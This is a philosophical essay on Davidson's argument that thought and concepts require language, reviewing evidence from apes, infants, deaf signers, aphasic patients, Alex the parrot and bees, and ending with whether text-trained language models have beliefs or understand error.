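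*The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* mentions, as a second limitation, that a registration may not capture how a belief relates to a person's other mental states. Given Davidson's holism, that would make it a poor substitute for belief, but it would still be a state that an ape attributes to someone else and that conflicts with what the ape knows.

For Davidson, it matters most whether the ape notices the conflict between the man's view and the facts. The same paper mentions a proposal that infants may follow another person's point of view from as early as six months without yet contrasting it with their own. An ape could likewise record both that King Kong has gone and that the man last saw him in the first haystack, and use each record when it needs it, without comparing the two. It would then predict the man's mistake without thinking of it as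 a mistake, and so would lack the concept of belief in Davidson's sense.

The ape evidence therefore supports something weaker than the robust concept. Apes probably keep track of where others last saw things, and it is fairly likely that they do this partly by noting what others could see. It is still an open question whether they also understand error. But they do more than the monkey Lurz imagined, which didn't consider whether its rival was right about the food. An ape that tracked only where things are would have no reason to expect the man to go to an empty haystack.

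### How early do infants manage it?

In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that infants of 15 months expect people to act on false beliefs. The infants watched a woman put a toy in one of two boxes. On some trials, the toy moved to the other box when she couldn't see it. On those trials, the infants looked longer when she reached into the box where the toy now was, as if they had expected her to look where she had left it. Two years later, Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported that two-year-olds look ahead to the place where a mistaken person is about to search, and the ape videos copied the design of that study.

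Other laboratories have had trouble repeating these findings. Kano and colleagues report that in attempts to repeat Southgate's test, infants and adults generally succeeded when the person they were watching had seen the object move and missed only its removal, but generally failed when she had missed both. The infants and adults may simply have looked at the last place the object was before it disappeared, which is the right place in the first version and the wrong place in the second. In some of the attempts, they did look at the wrong place more often than chance would predict. Apes showed no such bias in related tests, and they succeeded in the version that people generally failed.

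Adults understand false beliefs, so their failures on the looking-ahead test show that it can fail to detect this understanding. A toddler's failure is therefore weak evidence that she lacks the concept. But it also doesn't support the claim that she has it, which rested largely on tests of this kind. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) tested 66 two-year-olds with four different measures, and neither the looking-ahead test nor one based on communicating with a partner reproduced the original findings.

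Some of the positive results may also have simpler explanations. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) point out that infants could pass certain tests by tracking only whether someone is knowledgeable or ignorant. An infant who thought the woman didn't know where the toy was might expect her to choose the wrong box, without any idea of what she believed. *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* (2025) suggests that what someone else has seen can distort a nine-month-old's own memory of where an object is. An infant might then look at the wrong place because she herself thinks the object is there. Such memory errors can't easily explain the results with older infants, because the 18-month-olds in the study remembered the object's real location whatever the other person believed.

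The largest test so far came from ManyBabies 2, a collaboration that includes Baillargeon as well as researchers who had failed to repeat the early results. It began by testing the simpler distinction between knowledge and ignorance. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, found that 703 adults looked ahead differently depending on whether a person knew where something was. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference, although toddlers in pilot studies had looked ahead to where a person was going. The paper is a preprint, and it leaves open whether the toddlers lacked the ability or just didn't show it. Either way, a test in which toddlers don't distinguish knowledge from ignorance is unlikely to show whether they understand false belief.

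A different method has given a better result. In *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, Woo (2022) presented toddlers with agents who opened boxes for a protagonist who wanted a particular toy, which somebody had moved to another box. When the agents had seen the move, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box that now held the toy. When the agents had not seen it, toddlers preferred the one who opened the original box. They favoured the agent who was trying to help, which required them to take account of whether the agents had seen the move. This is harder to explain by a habit of looking at a particular place, but toddlers could succeed just by tracking where each agent last saw the toy. Toddlers have also started to talk, so their success is weaker evidence of thought without language than success at nine or 15 months would be.

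Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) defend the view that infants can reason about false beliefs. On this view, older children fail the Sally-Anne task because selecting an answer is too hard for them. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) instead describe two stages. Young children first learn to interact and communicate with someone who is acting on a false assumption, and only at preschool age can they reflect on that person's perspective and understand that beliefs can misrepresent the world. For example, a young child might see her father looking for his keys in the wrong drawer and hand them to him, long before she could say that he thinks they are in the drawer.

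If Moll and colleagues are right, talking two-year-olds have beliefs but don't yet understand that beliefs can be false, which counts against step 2 of Davidson's argument. He could reply that children at the practical stage already have enough of the concept of belief. But infants or apes might also have a practical understanding that doesn't involve judging anyone to be wrong, so this reply would make step 3 harder to defend. Roskies's dilemma is therefore still serious, even though the infant results she partly relied on look less secure than when she wrote.

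### Learning the concept and using it

Studies of apes and infants can only show whether some understanding of belief is possible without language. Studies of people with unusual histories of language can show what language contributes, including whether someone needs it to acquire the concept of belief or needs it every time they use the concept.

Some of the evidence for the claim about acquisition comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children created a new sign language after schools for them opened in the late 1970s. Children who arrived later learned it from the older ones and made it richer. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that signers who had learned the earliest form of the language used few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, even as adults. They also did badly on a false-belief test that used pictures and required very little language. Younger signers,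 who had more signs for mental states, did better. When Pyers and Senghas retested the older signers about two years later, those whose mental-state vocabulary had grown had also improved on the test.

The older signers had lived among other people for more than twenty years, so ordinary social experience had apparently not been enough for them to pass the test. That supports Davidson's idea that people learn about error by talking. But the groups were small, and Pyers and Senghas could not assign people at random to learn new signs. Another change over those two years, such as more contact with other signers, might have helped people both learn the signs and pass the test.

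The older signers are also a problem for Davidson. Before they could pass the test, they already used a language to tell each other about their lives, make plans and answer questions, so they were interpreters in his sense and plainly had beliefs. If they failed the test because they lacked the concept of belief, then step 2 is false, and the counterexample is competent adults rather than toddlers. If they had the concept all along, the study shows only that words for mental states make the concept easier to use in a demanding task, which doesn't support step 3.

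Studies of aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, help show whether people need language to use the concept of belief. In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man with severe aphasia who could no longer construct sentences and had great difficulty understanding them. He still passed tests that required him to work out what someone else would wrongly believe. In 2006, Apperly and colleagues described another patient with severely impaired grammar who passed such tests, as well as tests about what one person thinks another person thinks.

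These cases count against Bermúdez's claim that nobody can think about a thought without a sentence that expresses it. If the men could not form or understand a sentence like "She thinks the keys are in the drawer", it is hard to see which sentence they could have been using. They still knew many words, though, so the cases show only that reasoning about belief can survive the loss of grammar, not the loss of all language. Bermúdez could also suggest that an inner language remained intact when speech was damaged, but he would then need a reason to think that apes lack one.

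The men with aphasia are less of a threat to Davidson's argument, because they had talked for decades before their injuries. Read literally, step 3 implies that somebody who lost all language would also lose the concept of belief, and by step 2 every belief as well. Davidson doesn't need this implausible claim, because his argument from triangulation is about where the idea of error comes from. He could say that a creature with the concept must have a language or must once have had one, which would still exclude apes. But if people can still use the concept without grammar, then what they gained from conversation no longer depends on being able to form the sentences they learned it from. Davidson would then have to explain why they could have gained it only from conversation.

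## Do concepts require language?

An ape that expects a man to search the wrong haystack seems to know something about men and haystacks, but Davidson would have said that it has no concept of either. This follows if he was right about the concept of belief, but in "What Thought Requires" he also asked what it takes to have a concept of anything. Someone who rejects everything he said about surprise can still ask whether a bird that tells berries from pebbles thinks of anything as a berry.

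### Sorting and judging

If a tendency to eat berries were enough for having the concept of a berry, a tendency to seek warmth would be enough for having the concept of warmth. Davidson assumed that nobody wants to credit earthworms and sunflowers with concepts. In his view, they lack judgment, and having the concept of a berry means judging that some things are berries and others are not. A sunflower responds differently to light and shade, but it doesn't respond to things "as members of that class", as Davidson put it.

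Animals can learn to sort things in much more impressive ways than sunflowers do. In 1976 Richard Herrnstein and colleagues reported that pigeons could tell photographs with trees in them from photographs without, and some researchers took this as evidence that pigeons have the concept of a tree. Nelson (2019), in *What Frege asked Alex the parrot*, quotes a 1991 objection by the philosopher Colin Allen and Marc Hauser that people can learn to pick distributors out of a heap of car-engine parts by their shape, but this alone wouldn't give them the concept of a distributor. Davidson similarly said that someone could easily teach him to recognize planets, which look smaller than the moon and don't twinkle, without his having a clear idea of what a planet is.

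But the person sorting engine parts does have concepts. He lacks the mechanic's concept of a distributor because he doesn't know that it sends current to the spark plugs, but he may well think of the parts as round things with a ring of sockets. The example shows that sorting the right objects into a pile isn't enough for having our concept of them, but it doesn't show that a creature that sorts has no concept.

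Davidson granted that a horse can tell men from other animals, but he thought that any concept it had of them would be "nothing like ours." He argued that we would deny that someone had the concept of a man if he didn't know that fathers are men, that every man has a mother and a father, and that normal adults have thoughts. But a horse that knew none of this could still have a cruder concept of its own. Davidson recognized this, and said that the important question is whether animals have concepts at all, not whether they have a simpler set.

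For the stronger claim, Davidson relied on the example of an octopus trained to tell V from W. Its errors are errors only by its trainers' way of grouping the letters. If it reacts to a lopsided V as if it were a W, it may be grouping lopsided letters with Ws, and by that rule its response is correct. Whatever the octopus does will fit some rule, so Davidson would credit it with a concept only if it could recognize its own errors.

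A child's use of "cow" also fits many rules, and Davidson thought that further observation could narrow them down. It can do the same for the octopus. Its trainers could show it Vs that are lopsided, upside down or made of dots. If it reacts to every lopsided V as it does to a W, it groups letters differently from them. If it does so only in murky water, it has probably misread the letter. So we can find out how an octopus groups things and when it departs from its own grouping. But these tests don't show that the octopus ever notices such a departure, and Davidson's critics have to answer this part of his case.

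### The parrot that says "red"

The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars had reached a similar conclusion in 1956, in "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind". He imagined John, who works in a necktie shop and has only seen ties in daylight. After the shop installs electric lighting, John says that a tie is green, and a friend takes it outside and shows him that it is blue. After a few such episodes, John learns to call such a tie blue while still indoors, and later to say that it only "looks green". Sellars used the story to argue that saying "green" in front of green things is not enough to have the concept of green. One must also know in what conditions it is possible to tell a thing's color by looking, which requires many other concepts. He held that all awareness of kinds and resemblances depends on language.

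Robert Brandom developed this into inferentialism, the view that concepts get their content from their role in reasoning. As Nelson explains, Brandom compares a parrot that squawks "That's red" at red things to a thermostat. The parrot reliably makes the right sound, but it doesn't treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet", or as implying "That's colored". Brandom thinks that understanding a concept means knowing, in practice, both when to apply it and what follows from applying it, and the parrot has learned only when to make the sound.

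Brandom sets two requirements for having a concept, and only one of them obviously involves language. The first is practical mastery of what follows from what. The second is taking part in a public practice of giving and asking for reasons, in which speakers commit themselves to claims and hold one another to them. An animal might have some of the mastery without taking part in the practice. The chimpanzees that heard a rattle, chose the box and then saw a stone come out of it acted as if the rattle no longer gave them a reason to expect food there. An inferentialist can reply that a creature may respond to reasons without treating them as reasons, because treating them as reasons requires being able to challenge and defend them. This position is consistent, but it excludes the chimpanzees because they can't converse, without identifying anything they get wrong about boxes.

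The requirement also makes it harder to explain how anyone gets a first concept. Roskies (2004), in *Enzo and Me*, raised this difficulty for conceptualism, the view that people experience things only through concepts they already have. If that were so, she argued, experience could never supply the material for a new concept, and all concepts would have to be innate. *The Nonlinguistic Mind* similarly argues that philosophers who think concepts require language can't explain how anyone acquires them. A girl learning the word "dog" has to notice that the animal her father points at today is like the one he pointed at yesterday. If noticing this takes the concept of a dog, she needs the concept before she can learn the word.

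An inferentialist can say that the girl needs only what the pigeons have. She responds to dogs in one way and to cats in another, adults correct her words, and her responses gradually become part of a system in which "dog" excludes "cat" and implies "animal". Brandom says that having concepts is "not an all-or-none affair". That answers the charge, but it means the girl has a lasting ability to pick out dogs before she speaks, and all her later learning builds on that ability. The dispute is about whether the ability already counts as a concept.

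### Errors by the animal's own standard

Hans-Johann Glock, who holds that animals have simple thoughts, agrees with Davidson that telling things apart isn't enough for having concepts. He ties concepts to discriminations that we can assess as right or wrong, but he doesn't think they require language. A dog that carries off a stone it has taken for a bone has plausibly made a mistake, while a sunflower that turns towards a lamp has made no mistake about the sun.

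In *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, Glock concedes to Davidson that it is incongruous to say a dog took a stone for a bone, because the word "bone" has connections with skeletons and anatomy that go beyond anything the dog does. But he doesn't think this rules out simple thoughts. The octopus example raises a different problem for him. If we are the only ones who assess the dog's choice as wrong, the standard may be ours, and Davidson wanted one that belongs to the animal.

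Colin Allen tried to supply such a standard in *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999). He argued that researchers should look for animals that monitor their own sorting errors, which they can do without relying on language. Parellada (2021), in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds*, quotes the proposal in full. It is reasonable to credit an animal with a concept, such as the concept of a tree, if the animal:

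1. systematically tells some trees from some things that are not trees;
2. can detect some of its own errors in doing so; and
3. can learn to tell them apart better as a result of detecting those errors.

Suppose a jay that stores acorns picks up an acorn-shaped pebble, turns it over in its bill and drops it, and over the following weeks picks up fewer and fewer pebbles. No observer has to call its first choice a mistake, because the jay itself rejects the pebble. Allen argued that an animal can do this only if it has an internal standard of comparison that represents the world independently of how things look at the moment. Something in the jay has to connect the pebble's look with the weight and feel of an acorn. He thought this internal standard was worth calling a concept.

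Davidson would have said that the jay has only had two reactions, first to how the pebble looked and then to how heavy it was. Allen's third condition partly answers this, since the pebble's weight has changed how the jay responds to the look of pebbles. But simple forms of learning can also change an animal's responses. When an animal expects a reward and doesn't get it, an automatic process can weaken the response that led to the disappointment. If that counts as detecting an error, very simple learners will pass Allen's test for having concepts, and the test will be much broader than he intended. If it doesn't, he needs to explain what else detecting an error involves.

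Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney observed that infant vervet monkeys sometimes give the eagle alarm call for harmless birds, and even for a falling leaf, while adults reserve it mostly for birds that hunt monkeys. The infants meet the first condition, and they improve. But they might improve without noticing their mistakes, because adults respond to their correct calls and ignore the others. An animal that hesitated or corrected itself before receiving any reward or response from others would provide better evidence of error detection. Hampton's monkeys came close to this when they declined memory tests that they would probably have failed, but they doubted whether they remembered a picture, not whether something was of a certain kind.

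Parellada thinks that Allen's criteria suit the vervets much better than Davidson's do, because they allow us to credit the monkeys with beliefs about predators while denying them beliefs about what other monkeys believe. Davidson's criteria force us to deny both. This advantage doesn't depend on a strict reading of Allen's second condition. A monkey may have learned what eagles are like from its elders' reactions, much as children learn what cows are like.

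### What Alex could do

Brandom's parrot is imaginary, but the best-known real one was Alex, an African gray with whom the psychologist Irene Pepperberg worked for thirty years. By her account, he learned labels for more than fifty objects, seven colors, five shapes and quantities up to six. He also combined labels, calling a triangle "three-corner" and once asking for "rock corn", a phrase nobody had taught him. The researchers gave him a dried kernel, and he ate it.

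Pepperberg's method relied on the parrot's interest in what others were doing. One person held up an object that Alex liked and asked a second person about it, for example "What color?" If the second person answered correctly, the first praised them and gave them the object, but if they answered wrongly, the first scolded them and put the object out of sight for a while. The two people sometimes swapped roles, and Alex joined in. Nelson remarks that this looks very much like an attempt to bring a parrot into the kind of social practice Brandom describes.

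The philosophers Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels based an account of concepts partly on Alex's performance in *Animal minds and the possession of concepts* (2007). The account has two requirements, which *Conceptuality as a demarcation criterion for knowledge-that versus knowledge-how* illustrates with color. First, an animal has the concept of red only if something besides the redness of a red square determines whether it attends to the square's color or its shape. Second, it must represent red as one of the colors. When Pepperberg showed Alex a single object, he could answer either "What color?" or "What shape?" His answer changed with the question while the object stayed the same, so the sight of the object alone did not determine what he said.

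This meets the first requirement, but it is weaker evidence for the second. Alex may just have learned to choose from one set of words when he heard "color" and from another when he heard "shape". Nelson adds that this evidence is unlikely to convince an inferentialist, because nothing about a thing's shape follows from its being green. A test that Pepperberg published in 1987 gives better evidence. She showed Alex two objects and asked "What's same?" or "What's different?", and the right answer was the name of a category, such as "color" or "shape". He was usually right, even with objects he had not seen before. To say "color" when both things were green, he had to do more than attach a word to green.

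Nelson's own argument starts from Alex's work with numbers. The logician Gottlob Frege pointed out that if someone hands you a pack of cards and asks "How many?", you can't answer until you know whether to count the cards or the packs. So a number always applies to things of some kind. Nelson concludes that anyone who can answer "how many" questions must connect a number with another concept, which is the kind of connection inferentialists require.

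Alex named the size of sets of up to six things correctly 78.9% of the time, where guessing among six numbers would be right about one time in six. When Pepperberg put four groups on a tray, which differed in color and in kind of object, and asked him about just one of them, such as the blue wood, his accuracy was comparable to that of people. In another test she gave him the number and asked for the color, as in "What color is number six?" She had not trained him for this, but he was right 87.9% of the time and made no errors in the first ten trials. Once, when she asked about a set of five and the tray held no such set, he answered "none", a use of the word nobody had taught him.

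Alex was less reliable with zero. When Pepperberg hid objects under two cups, lifted one cup at a time and asked for the total, he got 84.3% right on first trials, but he kept answering "six" when one cup hid five objects and the other was empty.

The test with colors matters because researchers have found that some children can say how many marbles they see but can't hand over the number they are asked for. In Brandom's terms, they know when to apply a number word but not what follows from applying it. Alex could say how many objects were in a group and could also identify the group when given its number. Nelson takes this to show that Alex met Brandom's standard for at least some concepts.

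That gives Alex a little too much credit. Frege's analysis explains what makes an answer to "How many?" correct, and need not describe how the parrot reached his answer. Alex might have picked out the blue wood by eye and estimated how much of it there was, without inferring one thought from another. Nobody ever asked him to justify saying "four". He had some of the practical mastery that Brandom requires, and could do far more than the parrot in Brandom's comparison, but he did not give or ask for reasons.

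Alex also had words, so he is not a clear test of whether concepts require them. He didn't have a language in Davidson's sense, since nothing suggests that he worked out what his trainers believed. If he had concepts, Davidson was wrong. But someone who held only that concepts require some system of symbols could cite Alex as support, and there is evidence from apes that symbols make a difference. The psychologist David Premack showed chimpanzees a pair of objects, such as two identical cups, and let them choose between a pair of identical shoes and a pair made up of a bell and a ball. The right choice was the shoes, which look nothing like the cups but are also a matching pair. Premack found that chimpanzees succeeded after training with symbols but otherwise failed. In 1997 Roger Thompson, David Oden and Sarah Boysen reported that chimpanzees with no language training could succeed after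 learning only to associate one token with pairs of like things and another with pairs of unlike things.

Some birds seem to pass tests of this kind without tokens. *The Nonlinguistic Mind* cites crows and amazon parrots that passed, and argues that they must have concepts because they are aware of the abstract relations "same" and "different". In the crow study, which Anna Smirnova and colleagues published in 2015, the birds had previously practised only matching cards by color, shape or number of items. A sceptic could say that the crows were responding to how varied each card looked, since two different shapes look more varied than two identical ones. But this wouldn't explain why chimpanzees, which have excellent eyesight, needed tokens for the same task. On present evidence, symbols can help an animal use an abstract relation, but not every animal needs them.

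### Putting thoughts together in new ways

In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint, a requirement on thought that doesn't mention language. Anyone who can think that the kettle is hot and that the bath is empty can also think that the kettle is empty and that the bath is hot. In general, whoever can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. His reason was that a thought has parts. If thinking that the kettle is hot draws on one ability to think of the kettle and another to think of things as hot, each ability should be available for other thoughts. He did not require anyone to make sense of every combination, such as the thought that the number seven is hot.

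If a creature could think of hotness only in connection with kettles, we would have no reason to divide its thought into two parts, since it might have a single response to hot kettles. This is a good argument for requiring some recombination, and it also suggests what evidence to look for. Suppose a creature can think about three individuals and ascribe four properties to each, for a total of twelve thoughts. If it acquired these as twelve separate responses, it would have to learn about a fourth individual one property at a time. If it has an ability for each individual and each property, it can think four new thoughts as soon as it can think of the fourth individual.

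Davidson did not think recombination was enough. He described a language made up only of names, predicates and words such as "and" and "not". It would have infinitely many sentences but only finitely many simple ones, and an interpreter could state when each simple sentence is true without matching any name to an object. He concluded that there is no compelling reason to say that speakers of such a language talk about objects. For that he required pronouns or something that serves the same function. But his reasoning concerns what an interpreter needs to state when sentences are true, and it overlooks the kind of evidence Evans's requirement makes relevant. A speaker who learns a new name and at once uses it correctly with every old predicate is treating the name as a part with its own role in the sentence, whether or not her interpreter needs to treat it that way.

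Speakers meet the generality constraint easily, because grammar lets them put almost any name with almost any predicate. Elisabeth Camp argued in "Putting Thoughts to Work" (2009) that some other animals meet it too, but only in part. On her account, conceptual thinkers must be able to entertain many of the thoughts they could form by recombining their abilities, even when the situations they are thinking of are not in front of them. The two conditions are connected, because an animal that forms thoughts only when its surroundings prompt them will never form the combinations that its surroundings don't prompt.

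Baboons show that some recombination is possible without words, though theirs seems limited. Researchers working with Cheney and Seyfarth played wild baboons recordings in which a low-ranking female seemed to threaten a higher-ranking one, who screamed. The listeners reacted more strongly when the two females came from different families than when they were relatives. They evidently keep track of who outranks whom among many individuals, and can represent that order reversed. Nothing suggests that they can apply the same relation to lions and leopards, or wonder who would be in charge if the top female died. Camp sees more flexibility in animals that make and use tools, because a chimpanzee that strips a twig to fish for termites has to represent a situation that doesn't yet exist.

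Peter Carruthers thinks that even this is too strong a requirement for having concepts. In "Invertebrate Concepts Confront the Generality Constraint (and Win)", also from 2009, he defended a weaker version. If a creature can think that *a* is F, there must be some other thing that it could think is F and some other property that it could think *a* has. It needn't be able to form every combination. A honeybee meets this requirement because it can represent nectar as lying 200 meters to the north, nectar as lying to the west, and water as lying to the north. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which bees learned to fly down whichever corridor had the same color as the entrance. More strikingly, when the researchers replaced the colors with smells, the bees chose the corridor with the same smell as the entrance.

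The argument from undivided responses favors Carruthers over Evans. A few new combinations are enough to show that a thought has separable parts, and further combinations show only that the thinker can use those parts more widely. Carruthers meant the weaker version only as a condition on concepts, and he also looks for beliefs and goals that work together to guide what a creature does. This answers the possible objection that the weaker version lets in too much, such as a car's navigation system, which also combines places with directions. Language seems to give human thought its reach by letting people combine ideas that nothing in their surroundings or needs would have brought together. It is hard to say where concepts begin in the progression from bees to baboons to humans with language.

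### Facts and meanings

Davidson said that crediting earthworms and sunflowers with concepts would be "a terminological mistake". He thought it would hide an important difference, but his phrase also indicates that part of this dispute is about how to use the word "concept". Roskies notes that philosophers broadly agree that concepts pick out categories, but on little else. Some think concepts are abstract objects, like meanings, and others think they are something in the head. *The Genesis and Evolution of Concepts* separates philosophers who stipulate that concepts require language from those who think nobody has yet found a credible case of concepts without it, and evidence can bear only on the second claim.

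Several questions in this dispute are factual. One is whether the jay rejects the pebble before anything has gone wrong or only learns to do so from disappointment. Another is whether the baboon can apply the relation "outranks" outside its own troop. A third is whether tokens gave the chimpanzees a grasp of sameness or just drew their attention to it. People who disagree about the word "concept" could still agree on the answers.

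No experiment would settle other disagreements, because they are about what "concept" should mean. Brandom and Nelson could accept every one of Pepperberg's scores and still differ over whether Alex, who never defended an answer, had the concept of four. Carruthers and Evans could agree about what bees can represent and still disagree about whether bees have concepts. If having a concept includes giving reasons in speech, then concepts require language by definition, and we learn nothing new about chimpanzees by concluding that they lack concepts. Davidson's octopus example raises a factual question, whether an octopus can notice that it has misread a letter, and also a question about meaning, whether it must be able to notice this to have the concept of a V.

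People can still argue about what "concept" should mean, and some definitions are more useful than others. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, compared the study of the mind to the early study of gold. Chemists couldn't define gold before they understood atoms, so they began with its color, weight and hardness, compared many samples, and revised their classification as they learned more. Allen thinks researchers can treat rival philosophical accounts of the mind the same way, as starting points for experiments. Parellada answers that Allen's three conditions for having a concept are a proposal about how to use the word, even though researchers have to observe animals to find out which ones meet them. The conditions are a choice, as Parellada says, but what we learn by using them may give us reason to choose different ones, as Allen's comparison suggests.

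Boyle (2020), in *Don't Ask*, defends asking whether other creatures share our cognitive capacities, against a proposal to study the mechanisms instead because the answers so often become disputes about words. One reason to agree with her is that nobody knows yet whether "concept" is like "gold", which names a single kind of atom, or like "jade", which names two different minerals. If creatures that can correct their own sorting can usually also recombine their thoughts and draw conclusions from them, it will make sense to ask whether horses have concepts. If these abilities occur separately, as they may in Alex and the bees, it will be better to ask which of them horses have, and whether learning words would give horses any of the others.

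## What does Davidson's account imply for text-trained models?

A language model is a program that has learned, from an enormous amount of text, to predict how a passage continues. A text-trained model is one that has learned from text alone, without images, sensors or a body, which puts it in the opposite position to a horse, an animal that perceives the world but has no words. It can explain how a horse differs from a mule, although it has never encountered either. Davidson died before such models existed, but in two 1990 essays, "Turing's Test" and "Representation and Interpretation", he asked what a computer would need in order to think.

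Davidson had no objection to thinking machines in principle. He wrote that if a friend turned out to be made of silicon, he would still consider the friend a person and would change his mind about what people can be made of. His doubts were about how anyone could tell that a machine was thinking, and about what the machine must have done before it could think.

### Why typed answers aren't enough

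In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a woman and a computer and tries to tell which is the woman. Davidson modified the test so that the interrogator questions a single object and decides whether it thinks. He dropped the contest because tricks can fool anyone for a few minutes, and because a machine might think and still be easy to tell from a person.

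Suppose the object replies in good English, and its answers fit together and show knowledge of the world. Davidson agreed that this could not be an accident and that thought must be responsible for the replies. But the thought might be the programmer's. She may have understood how the words relate to things but given the machine only rules for relating words to other words. In that case, a reader is right to take the machine's sentences as meaningful, but the machine means nothing by them. Similarly, a recorded announcement that a platform is closed can be true even though the loudspeaker playing it has no beliefs about the platform.

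More questions wouldn't help, since the answers would only be more words. Davidson complained that Turing allowed too little outward evidence. He didn't object to relying on outward evidence alone, because he thought the judgment of a human interpreter was the only possible test of thought. When we talk to a stranger, we can see that she is a person and infer that she learned her words in the usual way, among the things they apply to. If we don't know her language, we can watch what she says as things happen around her. Turing's interrogator sees only the written answers, and so can't make that inference or observe how the speaker's words relate to events.

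Davidson therefore changed the test again, so that the interrogator can see the object and watch it interact with the world. If someone moves a cup from the table to the floor, the interrogator can check whether the object's answers change. For this to work, the object must respond to many of the same features of the world as the interrogator does, so its body matters. It doesn't need human sense organs, since blind people can perceive the same things as sighted people. Davidson couldn't say how much like a person the object had to be. He thought it best to treat thoughtfulness as a matter of degree, "as it surely is with a developing child", but he was less willing to attribute thought to animals.

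### Dogs and cogs

A machine could respond correctly to its surroundings and still not meet Davidson's conditions for meaning. For example, a computer with a camera might produce the sentence "That's a dog" whenever someone asks and a dog is in view, using a program its engineers may have installed yesterday. Davidson denied that such a computer would mean *dog* by "dog", and saw no reason to think that it meant anything at all.

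Davidson adapted an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show why a speaker's past matters. A man grows up among creatures that look exactly like dogs but are not dogs, which Davidson called cogs, and he learns the word "dog" from them. One day he meets a real dog and says, "That's a dog." He is mistaken, because his word applies to cogs, but a listener who didn't know his past would think he was right.

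In "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson imagined lightning striking a rotten log in a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact physical copy of him. The copy seems to recognize his friends and answers questions in what sounds like English. Davidson held that it would have no thoughts, because it has never learned anything from dealing with the world. Its strange origin did not by itself rule out thought, since he said that even a manufactured object could think if it can learn and "has learned from causal interactions with the world".

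The man raised among cogs has thoughts, and his history determines what they are about, but it doesn't follow that a creature with no history would have no thoughts. To reach that conclusion, Davidson needed the further premise that only past encounters could settle what the copy's words are about. Even if he was right, the copy would not stay thoughtless for long, since after some time among dogs it would have a history with them.

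### The 8:30 from Turin

Davidson applied his holism to machines too. Suppose we ask an airline's computer about flights from Turin to London, and it lists an Alitalia flight at 8:30 on Tuesday mornings. Davidson denied that the computer knew when the plane left, because it had no idea what a flight was, where Turin was, or even that Tuesday is a day of the week. Engineers could add these facts, and in principle any others. But until the machine contained much of the basic information that people have, he would say only that it represented the departure time, not that it had beliefs about it.

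He thought the same about desires. A player who wants to win at chess must have a general idea of winning, which applies to other activities too, and other desires that can compete with the desire to win, but a machine that only plays chess has neither.

### How a text-trained model measures up

A text-trained model has far more connected information than the airline's computer. It can work out that a passenger who arrives on Wednesday has missed the Tuesday flight, that Turin is in Italy, and that the traveller should set her watch back an hour in London. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model's outputs could be predicted from an underlying set of beliefs. Early models were often too incoherent for this to be useful, but highly capable ones were coherent enough for attributed beliefs to predict their behaviour. So if a web of beliefs requires only enough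 information and enough coherence, current models plausibly have one. Davidson would have accepted these results and still denied that the models believe anything, as he did with the heat-seeking missile.

The web of beliefs must also fit simple logic. Someone who believes that Tahiti is east of Honolulu should believe that Honolulu is west of Tahiti, and Davidson thought that states which often broke such connections would not be thoughts. In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) describe a case where ChatGPT's answers followed them. They told it about a bag of 1,000 marbles, of which 999 were large and red and one was small and blue. It gave a confidence of 99.9% that a marble drawn at random was red, and dropped this to zero when they added that the marble was small. However, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*,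 point out that models usually generate words partly at random, so the same question can get inconsistent answers on different occasions. How much this matters depends on how often it happens and on which subjects. A model that puts Honolulu west of Tahiti however the question is phrased meets Davidson's standard on that point. If its answer varies, it has no settled belief about Honolulu, but it may still have beliefs about other subjects, such as the marbles.

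Davidson requires that others be able to interpret a thinker, which involves matching the thinker's sentences to circumstances. Millions of people read what models write without difficulty, but a text-trained model has no circumstances to respond to except more text. Some researchers hope to solve this problem by looking inside the model. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts Davidson's radical interpreter, who can use only behavior, with a rival version by the philosopher David Lewis that allows evidence about internal mechanisms. Davidson argued that a full description of a program explains why the machine produces certain marks, but not what the marks are about. He compared it to numbering the animals in a mixed file of sheep and goats. You could pick out every animal by its number and still be unable to say that goats have horns, because you would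 lack the concept of a goat. This argument shows that internal evidence isn't enough by itself. It leaves open whether such evidence could help someone who can also observe what in the world the internal states go with, but for a text-trained model those observations are missing.

### Does a model grasp that it can be wrong?

Davidson's main argument turns on the concept of belief, so for him the main question about a model is whether it understands that it can be mistaken. A model can write "I was wrong about that." Cappelen and Dever say that ChatGPT explains the main philosophical theories of truth better than most people can, and that when asked, it replies that it aims to give true answers. Such output is weak evidence of that understanding, because a system that only imitated what people write would produce the same output.

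Cappelen and Dever have a better argument from how models develop. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because evolution preserved hearts that pumped it. Training similarly preserves whatever settings inside a model help it predict text, and people wrote most of that text to say something true. They conclude that the model acquires the aim of producing truths. But training rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, including their errors. If most writers repeat the same myth about Napoleon's height, the prediction that scores best is the myth. The philosopher Emma Borg, whom they quote, says that the norm for a model's outputs is plausibility, not truth. Having an aim in this sense also doesn't amount to understanding, since a heart has the function of pumping blood without any concept of blood.

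*Language Without Propositions* (2026), a preprint, argues that models state falsehoods fluently because truth can't constrain what they write in the way factual discourse requires. On its account, models have no internal representation of propositions as things that are true or false. If that is correct, they lack what Davidson required for belief. But their mistakes alone don't establish this claim about how they work inside, since people who understand truth also say false things with confidence.

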